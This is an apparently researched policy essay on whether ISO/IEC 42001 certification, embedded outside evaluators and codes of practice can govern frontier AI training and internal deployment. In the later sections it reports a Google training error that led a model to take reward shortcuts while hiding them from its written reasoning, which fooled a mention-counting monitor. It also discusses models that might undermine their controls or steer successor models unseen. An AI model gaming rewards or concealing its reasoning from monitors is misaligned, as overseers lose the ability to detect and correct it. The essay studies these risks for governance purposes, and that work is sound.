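An auditor would have little basis for objecting to the scope, since no clause requires it to include training. The platform division can also justify excluding the development controls, since it doesn't train models. The auditor could object if the company described the system as covering all its AI work, but the company could then just correct the description.

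The risk criteria are easier to fault. The risk assessment has to cover consequences for societies, but a limit of $5 million in company losses provides no way to judge deaths among the public. An auditor could reasonably record a nonconformity. The company might respond by adding a scale for harm to society and requiring the head of the division to personally approve any risk rated "high" on it.

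The impact assessment is the minimal system's weakest point. Customer access is within the scope, so clause 6.1.4 requires the company to determine the consequences of foreseeable misuse of that access. The standard's list of definitions doesn't cover "foreseeable", but the company would struggle to call virus requests unforeseeable when it has built a filter to block them. Leaving them out of the assessment therefore looks like a clear nonconformity.

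The case would be harder if there were no filter and only the research division knew about the test results. The platform division could argue that the results belong to another organization, because in the standard "organization" means only the part of a company within the scope. But clause 8.1 requires an organization to control relevant products from outside it, and the division's argument implies that the model is such a product. The auditor could therefore ask what the division did to find out about the model's dangers. This reading is plausible, but the company could dispute it, and the clause does not specify what information a supplier must hand over.

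If the company has adopted Annex A's controls on impact assessment, the auditor could also argue that they cover training. But Annex B lets an organization define its own life-cycle stages, so the platform division could start the life cycle on the day it receives a finished model. It would not have to justify departing from other advice in Annex B either, since organizations need not explain in the statement of applicability which guidance they follow.

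Suppose the auditor persuades the company to add virus misuse to its impact assessment. The company rates the consequences as severe, calls the likelihood very low because of the filter, and accepts the risk. The auditor can still ask how the company estimated the likelihood, because clause 6.1.2 requires a process that produces consistent and valid results. Clause 7.2 also requires evidence that people whose work affects the organization's AI performance are competent, so the auditor could ask who judged the filter and what that person knows about biology.

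These questions could lead the company to hire a biologist, test the filter properly and find a weakness it can repair. But if the biologist concludes that the risk is still high, the head of the platform division can sign the form and keep selling access. The corrected system appears to conform to the standard, but it still does not cover the training run, the research division's own use of the model or the publication of its weights.

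### How secure is the extended system?

The extended system should also pass an audit, since the standard allows each of its additions. It places stricter requirements on the company, too. If researchers continue a run that the Safety Board has halted, that is a nonconformity, and the company has to address its causes.

The company can still change the system. Clause 6.3 requires it to plan its changes but does not forbid it to weaken a safeguard. Management could raise the threshold from a doubling of novices' scores to a tripling, or dissolve the Safety Board, as long as it planned the change and updated its documents. An auditor could ask whether the company had reassessed the risks, as clause 8.2 requires when an organization proposes significant changes. If it had, and management had accepted the result, the auditor would have no clear ground for insisting on the old threshold. Keeping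 that threshold in place would require something outside the standard, such as a law, a contract or a board that management cannot dissolve.

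## What does a certificate show about a frontier developer?

The imaginary developer could seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for either its minimal management system or its extended one. The two certificates would look much alike, though only the extended system covers the training run that produced the dangerous model. The conclusions an outsider can draw from either certificate depend on what the auditors examined and in which part of the company.

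### How certification works

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certifying bodies, many of them private firms, audit companies and charge them a fee. Accreditation bodies check that the certifying bodies are competent and impartial. For example, BSI (2026) announced in March that the American accreditation body, ANAB, had approved it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI already had approval from the British and Dutch accreditation bodies.

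Certifying bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many of the requirements in both. The process runs as follows:

1. **Application.** The company states the scope it wants certified, describes its processes and names any consultants who helped build the system. The certifying body can decline the job.
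2. **Stage 1 audit.** Auditors read the company's documents and judge whether the system is ready for a full audit. They use what they learn to choose evidence for the next stage.
3. **Stage 2 audit.** Auditors interview staff and examine records to find out whether the company does what its documents prescribe.
4. **Decision.** Someone outside the audit team decides whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major nonconformity, while an acceptable plan is enough for a minor one.
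5. **Surveillance.** Auditors return at least once a calendar year, and for the first time within twelve months of the decision. They need not go through the whole system again.
6. **Recertification.** A fuller audit takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires.

Auditors cannot read everything, so they take samples. Suppose a developer has records of 40 safety tests and the auditors pick five at random. If staff botched ten of the tests, the auditors have a 78% chance of picking at least one botched test. If staff botched only one, the chance is 12.5%. Auditors who look first where the risk seems highest can do better, but sampling is still much better at finding bad habits than a single bad decision. That suits a brake factory, but at a frontier developer, one decision to release one model could matter more than everything else in the files.

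Timing is also a problem, because a developer can train and release several models between yearly visits. The developer must tell the certifying body without delay about major changes to its management system. These would presumably include dissolving the extended system's Safety Board, but the listed examples don't include releasing a new model.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. During a transition period that can run into 2027, a team leader may count information-security audits in place of AI audits.

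The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning, software development and the client's line of business. The rules do not mention knowledge of viruses or weapons. The certifying body sets its own criteria for the technical fields within the scope, and it may bring in a biologist to advise the auditors, but the biologist cannot act as an auditor. The team could therefore get good advice on the developer's virus tests if someone on it recognized the need.

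ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about scope than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets a company draw its own boundary. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifying body must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". Training would seem to be a significant process for a model that the platform division sells. Even if the auditors accept a boundary that excludes training, they must check that the risk assessment deals with services and activities that cross it. The platform division would then have to account for what it receives from the research division, and would have difficulty claiming that it didn't know about the virus results.

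So a conscientious certifying body could refuse to certify the minimal system as drafted. But "the AI system" most naturally means the one the company has put forward, so the rule might not cover a model used only by researchers or the publication of weights by another division. The certifying body also decides what counts as significant, and the company is its customer.

The certifying body must check that the company has identified the controls its own risk assessment requires and achieved the objectives it set for itself. Neither check tests whether the public should bear the remaining risk. NABCB also reproduces a note that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit.

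Confidentiality restricts both what auditors see and what they can tell others. Before the audit, the certifying body asks whether the client will withhold any sensitive records, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their work without those records, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Otherwise, the audit goes ahead without the records. The findings stay confidential unless the client agrees to disclose them.

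The public can find out whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is by asking the certifying body, although a client can have this information restricted in exceptional cases. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it rests, but readers cannot learn from a version number which controls the company left out, and the statement itself need not be public. Finally, the certificate must state that it does not authorize the labelling of products, so a developer may advertise a certified management system but may not call its model certified.

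### Which developers hold certificates?

Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. Schellman, a certification body accredited by ANAB, issued the certificate. In the announcement, Anthropic mentioned policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems but did not quote the certificate's scope. It directed readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard but gives no scope.

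These statements do not establish whether research, training runs or unreleased models fall inside the certified system. The mention of development suggests the scope may be broad, while the help page suggests it may center on commercial services. The scope affects how to read Anthropic's claim that certification validates its risk frameworks, because auditors will have examined the company's capability thresholds only if the certified system includes them.

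OpenAI does not list an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, shows which products its security and privacy audits cover, and its *Trust Portal* lists four ISO certifications in the same two fields. One of them, for information security, covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, all of which are services that customers buy.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also defines its certificate by service. In November 2024 it announced certification for Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and for three other named products. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings. The certificate is useful to a bank that wants to build on Bedrock, but it shows little about how Amazon decides whether to train a model of its own. Google has also announced a certificate for its cloud services.

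Service-based scopes make sense because most people who ask for certificates are corporate buyers with questions about the products they use. But such a scope directly addresses only one of a frontier developer's four main decisions, the decision to offer a model to customers.

### Do certified firms behave differently?

The best evidence comes from older standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with similar non-adopters in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Among surviving firms, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

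Growth in sales does not prove that the management system improved the firms, because some customers buy only from certified suppliers. The injury figures are more relevant to safety, and they show a modest effect. But ISO 9001 is a quality standard, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising.

Environmental management offers a closer parallel, because pollution harms people outside the firm. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others did, even after accounting for past emissions, past compliance and the possibility that cleaner plants were more likely to seek certification. No statistical correction for self-selection is perfect, but this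 is evidence that a voluntary system with weak penalties can change behaviour.

The average includes some firms that adopt a standard mainly on paper. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities that had implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental performance after certification than those that had implemented it poorly. Both groups had passed their audits, so a buyer could not have distinguished them by the certificate alone.

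Who pays the auditor may matter as well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Under the usual arrangement, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

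Certifying bodies may not advise their clients on management systems or carry out their internal audits, which addresses part of this problem. But the client still selects and pays the certifying body, which is the arrangement that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed.

The finding about paper adoption probably carries over well to frontier AI, since it concerns the limits of audits and has little to do with pollution itself. The encouraging result on ISO 14001 is harder to transfer. The facilities that Potoski and Prakash studied were already subject to the Clean Air Act, and regulators collected data on their emissions. The management system helped on top of those rules, so the study cannot show what it would have achieved without them. A frontier developer often has no comparable external limit.

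There are too few frontier developers for a study of matched firms, and ISO/IEC 42001 is so new that neither AWS nor Anthropic has completed its first three-year certification cycle. It is reasonable to expect certification to improve records and reduce routine failures. It may also lower the chance of catastrophe, but the evidence from factories cannot establish that.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

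Certification auditors visit periodically, but in the second half of 2026 some developers began to let outside researchers work on their premises for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this practice. Outsiders used to test the finished model shortly before release, by which time some of the worst dangers might already have arisen during internal use. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company runs it. The evaluators' work on these procedures and controls overlaps with that of an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor.

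Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the deepest access so far. In October, Anthropic gave "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories defined beforehand. It is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

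OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements that vary by evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms, which are useful to compare with a certification audit and with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
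|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The management system within its certified scope | Risks from the company's models and research | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Basis for judgement | The standard and the company's own rules | METR's view of the evidence | Transluce's view of how well the tests reveal deception and similar behaviour |
| Time inside | Periodic visits over three years | About eleven weeks for an assessment completed in October | Six weeks from early December |
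| Payment | Fees from the company | None, apart from free use of models | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the public gets | Scope and status | A report with redactions | A report on released models only, with redactions |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such access can produce. It covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR assessed whether Anthropic's answer was right and published its doubt, whereas a certification auditor could have asked whether Anthropic had a process for checking that threshold and had followed it.

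A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows the weakness of the arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

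Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, as they do with a certification audit. They are still better informed than readers of a certificate, because they know what METR concluded and that the company removed evidence. It is debatable whether this is meaningful oversight, and Aswad (2026) presses that question about Anthropic's approach in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*.

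OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that exists only inside the company, but may not publish results about it. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

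The other pilots go further into training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including during internal use. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

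Even the pilots that cover training leave much of a company unexamined. Transluce's six weeks on alignment tests will not show whether managers corrected last year's failures, or whether an employee who reported a danger was punished for it. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit ordinarily covers both. In the case of the virus finding, an evaluator with biological expertise could try to break the platform division's filter, while an auditor could establish whether the head of the division had seen the result before accepting the risk.

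## Can a management system govern the decision to train a model?

ISO/IEC 42001 fits a training run awkwardly, mainly because it is designed for organizations that start with a purpose and then find a system to serve it, as a hospital does when choosing an X-ray tool. A frontier developer about to start a large training run knows the budget, the data and the number of chips, but it has no single purpose for the model and can only estimate what the model will be able to do.

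### Risks that come before a purpose

Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend partly on prompts, connected tools and the systems it later becomes part of. A developer therefore cannot list all the uses of a general-purpose model, even after training. The developer could accurately give the purpose of the training run as "to produce a more capable model", but an assessor would learn nothing from that about who might be harmed.

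Forecasts help to some extent. Developers can train small models first and extrapolate from their results, though this predicts overall performance better than particular skills. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

Some dangers also arise before anyone uses the model. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and a thief can take one before any product exists. Training can also leave a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that training the models in its report produced pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about, although other evidence brings its overall judgement to "very unlikely". An impact assessment that starts with customers and their uses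 could miss both dangers.

### Where a run falls in the AI life cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which also sets out a generic life cycle for AI systems. It begins with inception, when somebody decides to turn an idea into a system. Design and development come next, followed by verification and validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring. A system in use may also go through continuous validation and re-evaluation, and the cycle ends with retirement.

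A large training run is part of the design and development stage. An organization would most naturally refuse one at the end of the inception stage, when it has considered objectives, risks and costs and must decide whether to go ahead. Formal testing is a separate stage after development, when the model's weights already exist.

ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes the life cycle as a set of processes that can overlap and repeat. This suits frontier training better, because developers test and adjust a model many times before finishing it. Training would come mostly under implementation, the ordinary work of building a system's parts. ISO/IEC 5338 builds on a systems-engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which has a process for managing a portfolio of projects. That process includes cancelling projects whose risks outweigh their benefits, but the risks it covers are those to the organization.

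Both life cycles apply to an AI system, but a training run produces a model, which may later go into several systems, such as a chatbot, a coding agent and a tool for chemists. Each system can have its own inception stage, with a documented purpose and a careful risk assessment, after the training run has finished. A developer that starts a new life cycle for every product could therefore follow all the stages and never examine the decision to train. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 lets organizations define their own stages, so the developer could also start the life cycle when it requests chips for the training run.

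### What the European Code requires during training

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary text that developers can use to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models, not to the systems built on them, so it avoids the difficulty just described. It also covers development before a model reaches the market.

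Under Measure 1.2, developers carry out lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout the life cycle. They can define these points by training compute (the computation used to train the model), time or stage of development, among other things. For example, a developer might test a saved version of the model each time its training compute doubles. The developer chooses the points but must describe and justify them in its safety framework. Depending on the results, it may need to carry out a broader assessment or a full one. A full assessment is required before the model goes on the market, whatever the earlier results. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on documenting the computing resources a system uses, but it does not link the timing of tests to training compute.

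The developer also defines measurable tiers of capability for the main risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. Under Measure 4.2, the developer "will only proceed with the development", marketing or use of a model if it has determined by these criteria that the model's risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before proceeding.

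This probably means that a training run has to wait, though the Code does not say so explicitly. The developer must take its measures "prior to proceeding", and further training is surely a way of proceeding with development. But the steps the Code lists are to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model from the market, to add safeguards, and to repeat the assessment, and they do not include suspending the run.

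Measure 4.2 is harder to apply to the start of a training run, because there is no model to assess yet. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. A company that expected its next run to produce such a model would have difficulty arguing that the risk was unforeseeable.

The developer still writes the criteria. It must give its framework to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, and later send a report explaining how it decided to proceed with development. That report is due before the model goes on the market, possibly months after the training run ends, so the AI Office may learn the developer's reasons too late to influence the run.

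The Code addresses theft more directly. In Commitment 6, developers agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. It exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download.

### What Google and Anthropic have committed to

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google applies its risk process "as appropriate" throughout development, but the checks it ties to a specific point come late. It assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before the first external deployment, and it looks for material changes in capability when it completes a post-training run, a later phase of training that refines an existing model.

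If a model crosses a threshold for misuse, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, Google uses two criteria to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The first, safeguards against misuse, is required only for external deployment. The second, security of the model's weights, also applies to further development. Security must reach a recommended level, or Google must judge it adequate for another reason, such as that it matches the protection similar models receive. Weak security could therefore delay a training run in principle, but a dangerous test result alone would not.

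This makes some sense, because a well-guarded model in training cannot help a terrorist. The argument is weaker for a model that might act against its developers. Google has separate safeguards for dangerous capabilities in AI research and for models that might undermine human control, but it does not require those for further development either.

Anthropic's commitments used to be firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise its commitments, but accepts that it had seemed to bind itself to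 pause unilaterally.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unconditionally, though it has made commitments that depend on competitors' behaviour. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company's risk reports are still meant to explain whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks.

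This argument may be right about competition, but it also counts against relying on ISO/IEC 42001. A rule in a company's management system is a unilateral commitment too, and management can change it when rivals pull ahead. Anthropic itself concludes that third-party governance of all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its recommendations.

One of Anthropic's thresholds shows that a company can write criteria that apply before a model exists. The threshold concerns AI that automates research, and Anthropic considers it met if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of that automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports a 10 November filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The measures Anthropic plans at this level include ambitious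 security projects and central logs of all critical development work, but not a halt to training.

Later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Training can continue during a pause in general release. The company seems to regard the speed of development as a separate problem. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an October roadmap in which Anthropic suggested that policies against dangerous deployment may also need to address how fast development proceeds.

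### One run under two management systems

Suppose the imaginary developer's research division asks for 30,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost $144 million. In the company's test on harmless stand-ins for virus work, novices without AI score 20 points out of 100. The company's threshold is double that score, or 40.

| Point in the run | Minimal system | Extended system |
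|---|---|---|
| Request for chips | The finance department checks the cost | Staff forecast a score of 34 to 50 from smaller models, and the Safety Board approves the run on condition that they test it on days 25, 50 and 75 |
| First day | The research division secures the weights as it sees fit | Staff confirm that the agreed protection against theft is working |
| Day 25 | No test | Novices score 29 with the model's help, and the run continues |
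| Day 50 | A curious researcher tries the test, gets 44 and tells a few colleagues | Novices score 44, and the halting rule suspends the run |
| Next audit | Auditors examine customer access | Auditors check the forecast, the test records and the Safety Board's decision |

On day 50, nobody has broken a rule of the minimal system, because research is outside its scope. The platform division may not hear about the result until it receives the finished model.

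The extended system produces a decision, but it may not be a good one. A half-trained model may follow instructions poorly, so testers would have to refine a copy before trying it with novices, and a quick trial could still understate what the finished model will do. The Safety Board might want a three-week trial with more people. Unless the developer can use the chips for other work in the meantime, the delay would cost about $30 million, a fifth of the budget for the run. The prospect of that expense gives the developer a reason to test less, as in Coglianese and Lazer's model.

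After the trial, the Safety Board could end the run, remove some biological data and resume, or let training continue behind stronger security. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the company to follow its own halting rule, but it does not rank these options. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, the company could resume only after determining that the risk was acceptable. If it had declared a score of 40 unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards that met its criteria or change the criteria in a way it could justify to the AI Office.

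### A training error at Google

Some training failures don't involve a threshold. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut earns the reward without doing the task properly, as when a coding model rigs a program to pass its tests without fixing the fault. Penalizing the reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning shortcuts while it continues to take them.

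Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words about such shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visibility of the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

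A corrective-action process would probably not have caught the mistake, because clause 10 applies only once somebody has noticed a nonconformity. A monitor that counted mentions of cheating would have recorded an improvement. The developer would have had to compare the model's reasoning with its actual solutions to detect the problem, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organization choose what to measure. The standard also does not require event logs during training. Anthropic plans to keep central logs and search them for training processes that depart from its published principles, which is closer to what is needed to detect such a fault.

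Once the company knew of the error, the standard would have been more useful. If the management system contained a rule against penalizing written reasoning, the company would have to find out how the penalty got into the run, look for the same fault in other runs, including those for production models, and then check that the repair worked. Google's comparison between runs is a good example of such a check, and Google made it without needing a certificate.

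Even without such a rule, clause 8.1 requires an organization to review the consequences of unintended changes and to mitigate adverse effects as necessary. An accidental penalty fits that description well if training is within scope. The company could still treat the matter lightly, because corrective action need only be appropriate to the effects, and the effects of a small experimental run may look minor. But the same fault in a large run could produce a model whose written reasoning no longer reliably indicates its behaviour. Correcting the procedure would not repair that model, and the developer might have to repeat part of the training.

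### Is there already room for a gate before training?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that a developer needs no new standard to require approval before a training run. Clause 6.3, on planning changes, offers them only limited support because it concerns changes to the management system itself. Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 help more because they require risk and impact assessments when an organization proposes significant changes, before it makes them. Control A.6.2.2 also calls for documented requirements for a new system, and Annex B recommends deciding whose approval each stage of development needs.

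These provisions give an auditor more grounds to question a training decision than critics of the standard may suppose. If training is within the scope, the auditor can ask for a risk assessment dated before the run began. A developer with no such document would have to explain why spending $144 million on a more capable model was not a significant change.

However, none of these clauses makes the start of a run depend on what the assessment finds. Annex A's deployment control requires an organization to meet its own requirements before it deploys a system, but the annex has no equivalent for training. A developer can add one, as the extended system does, and auditors can then hold the company to it. But a 100-day run can begin and end between two yearly audits. An auditor who later discovered that researchers had bypassed the Safety Board could make the company fix its procedure, but only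 after the model had been trained.

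## Does it cover models used only inside the company?

ISO/IEC 42001 suits a model used inside the company better than it suits a training run. A developer whose engineers write code with its own model is using AI, just as the hospital is. But the model's work can be very different from what AI does at the hospital, because some of the code is used to build the next model.

### The case for fit

By the time a developer deploys a model internally, it knows who will use the model, for which tasks, on which computers and with what permissions, which it could not have known before training. Ziosi and colleagues find it uncertain how developers should define scope and context for a general-purpose model, but they suggest that internal deployments may be an exception because both are well defined there. They were not writing about ISO/IEC 42001, but the point also applies to that standard, since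 an assessor can work with a purpose such as "write and test code for the research division".

The company can set rules for its internal models under the Annex A controls on use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that outsiders need about these models, including the tasks they perform, how long they work without human steering, which uses the company prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A developer could write a rule for each of these under the control on processes for responsible use. An auditor could then check the list of employees with access against the logs.

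Internal use also generates plenty of records. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular figures on how well a company oversees its AI agents. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives some of these figures. In August, Anthropic's real-time monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions, out of more than a billion decisions. A separate system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers. A developer could adopt these figures as its measurements under clause 9. An auditor could then verify that people read the 50 transcripts, but couldn't use the standard to judge whether 50 is enough.

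### When the user is also the builder

Annex B's advice on use, which includes approved sources and costs, suits a firm choosing a finished tool for a business process. Unlike the hospital's X-ray tool, a developer's unreleased model may help build its successor by writing training code, running experiments and producing data, so a flaw in it could harm people who only ever encounter a later model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that testing before release, which is normal for cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer, is an inadequate way to manage the risks of AI.

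*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that internal deployment needs its own governance. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear there first, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. The company has a strong incentive to use these systems for AI research, where a misaligned system could influence later ones without anyone outside being able to notice. Stix and colleagues also worry that a small group in control of very capable systems could gain a great deal of power without outside scrutiny.

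They make five proposals:

- Developers should test internal systems for hidden misaligned aims and keep them under control.
- Written policies should settle who may use each system, and for what.
- A technical team should manage internal deployments, with a separate board to oversee it.
- Companies should share selected information about these systems with governments and other trusted parties.
- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies.

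Usage policies and an oversight board would fit easily into an ISO/IEC 42001 system, and a company could add the tests as its own controls. Sharing information with governments and planning for emergencies are harder to cover, because the company's management system cannot require a government to read the information or take part in an emergency exercise.

Charnock and colleagues think the word "exclusively" is a mistake. A model that customers can also buy may review code or generate training data inside the company, and they would count any model that does such privileged work. The standard covers such models because it applies to an organization's use of AI whether or not anyone else uses the same system.

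ISO/IEC 42001 handles constant change less well. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that customers push a company towards stable versions and discrete releases, while internal systems face no comparable pressure. Staff may retrain an internal system on the company's own code, connect it to other systems and make variants of it. It can start as an experiment and become essential to daily work without a formal launch. The standard requires new assessments when significant changes occur, so a long series of small changes might never trigger one.

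### How much of the work do models do?

Stix and colleagues were partly forecasting when they wrote in April 2025, but companies have since published figures that make heavy internal use look routine. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% at the latest count, with human developers reviewing it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had put its own share at 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

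Eight times the code need not mean eight times the research progress, since a model can type out what a person has designed. Anthropic's September index measures research more directly. Claude, the company's model, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Leading means, roughly, that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was below 1% in February, IT之家 reports. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, though it did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

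To produce the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Using Claude to grade its own contribution leaves the result open to question, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to attribute to grading error alone.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator, assessed Anthropic in the autumn and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in its model improvement to AI assistance. The size of that acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

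Most of these figures combine released and unreleased models. Evidence on unreleased models alone is thinner and consists mainly of dates. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists several. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, and GPT-5 for a documented three weeks, possibly longer. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, when it planned to give access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, and report that those staff had an average fourfold productivity gain.

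Longer periods of internal-only use may return if models become valuable mainly for doing research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, while a fifth expected public deployment. Twenty people's expectations are weak evidence, but their reasoning is easy to follow, since a company that sells such a model also speeds up its competitors.

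### California's duties on internal use

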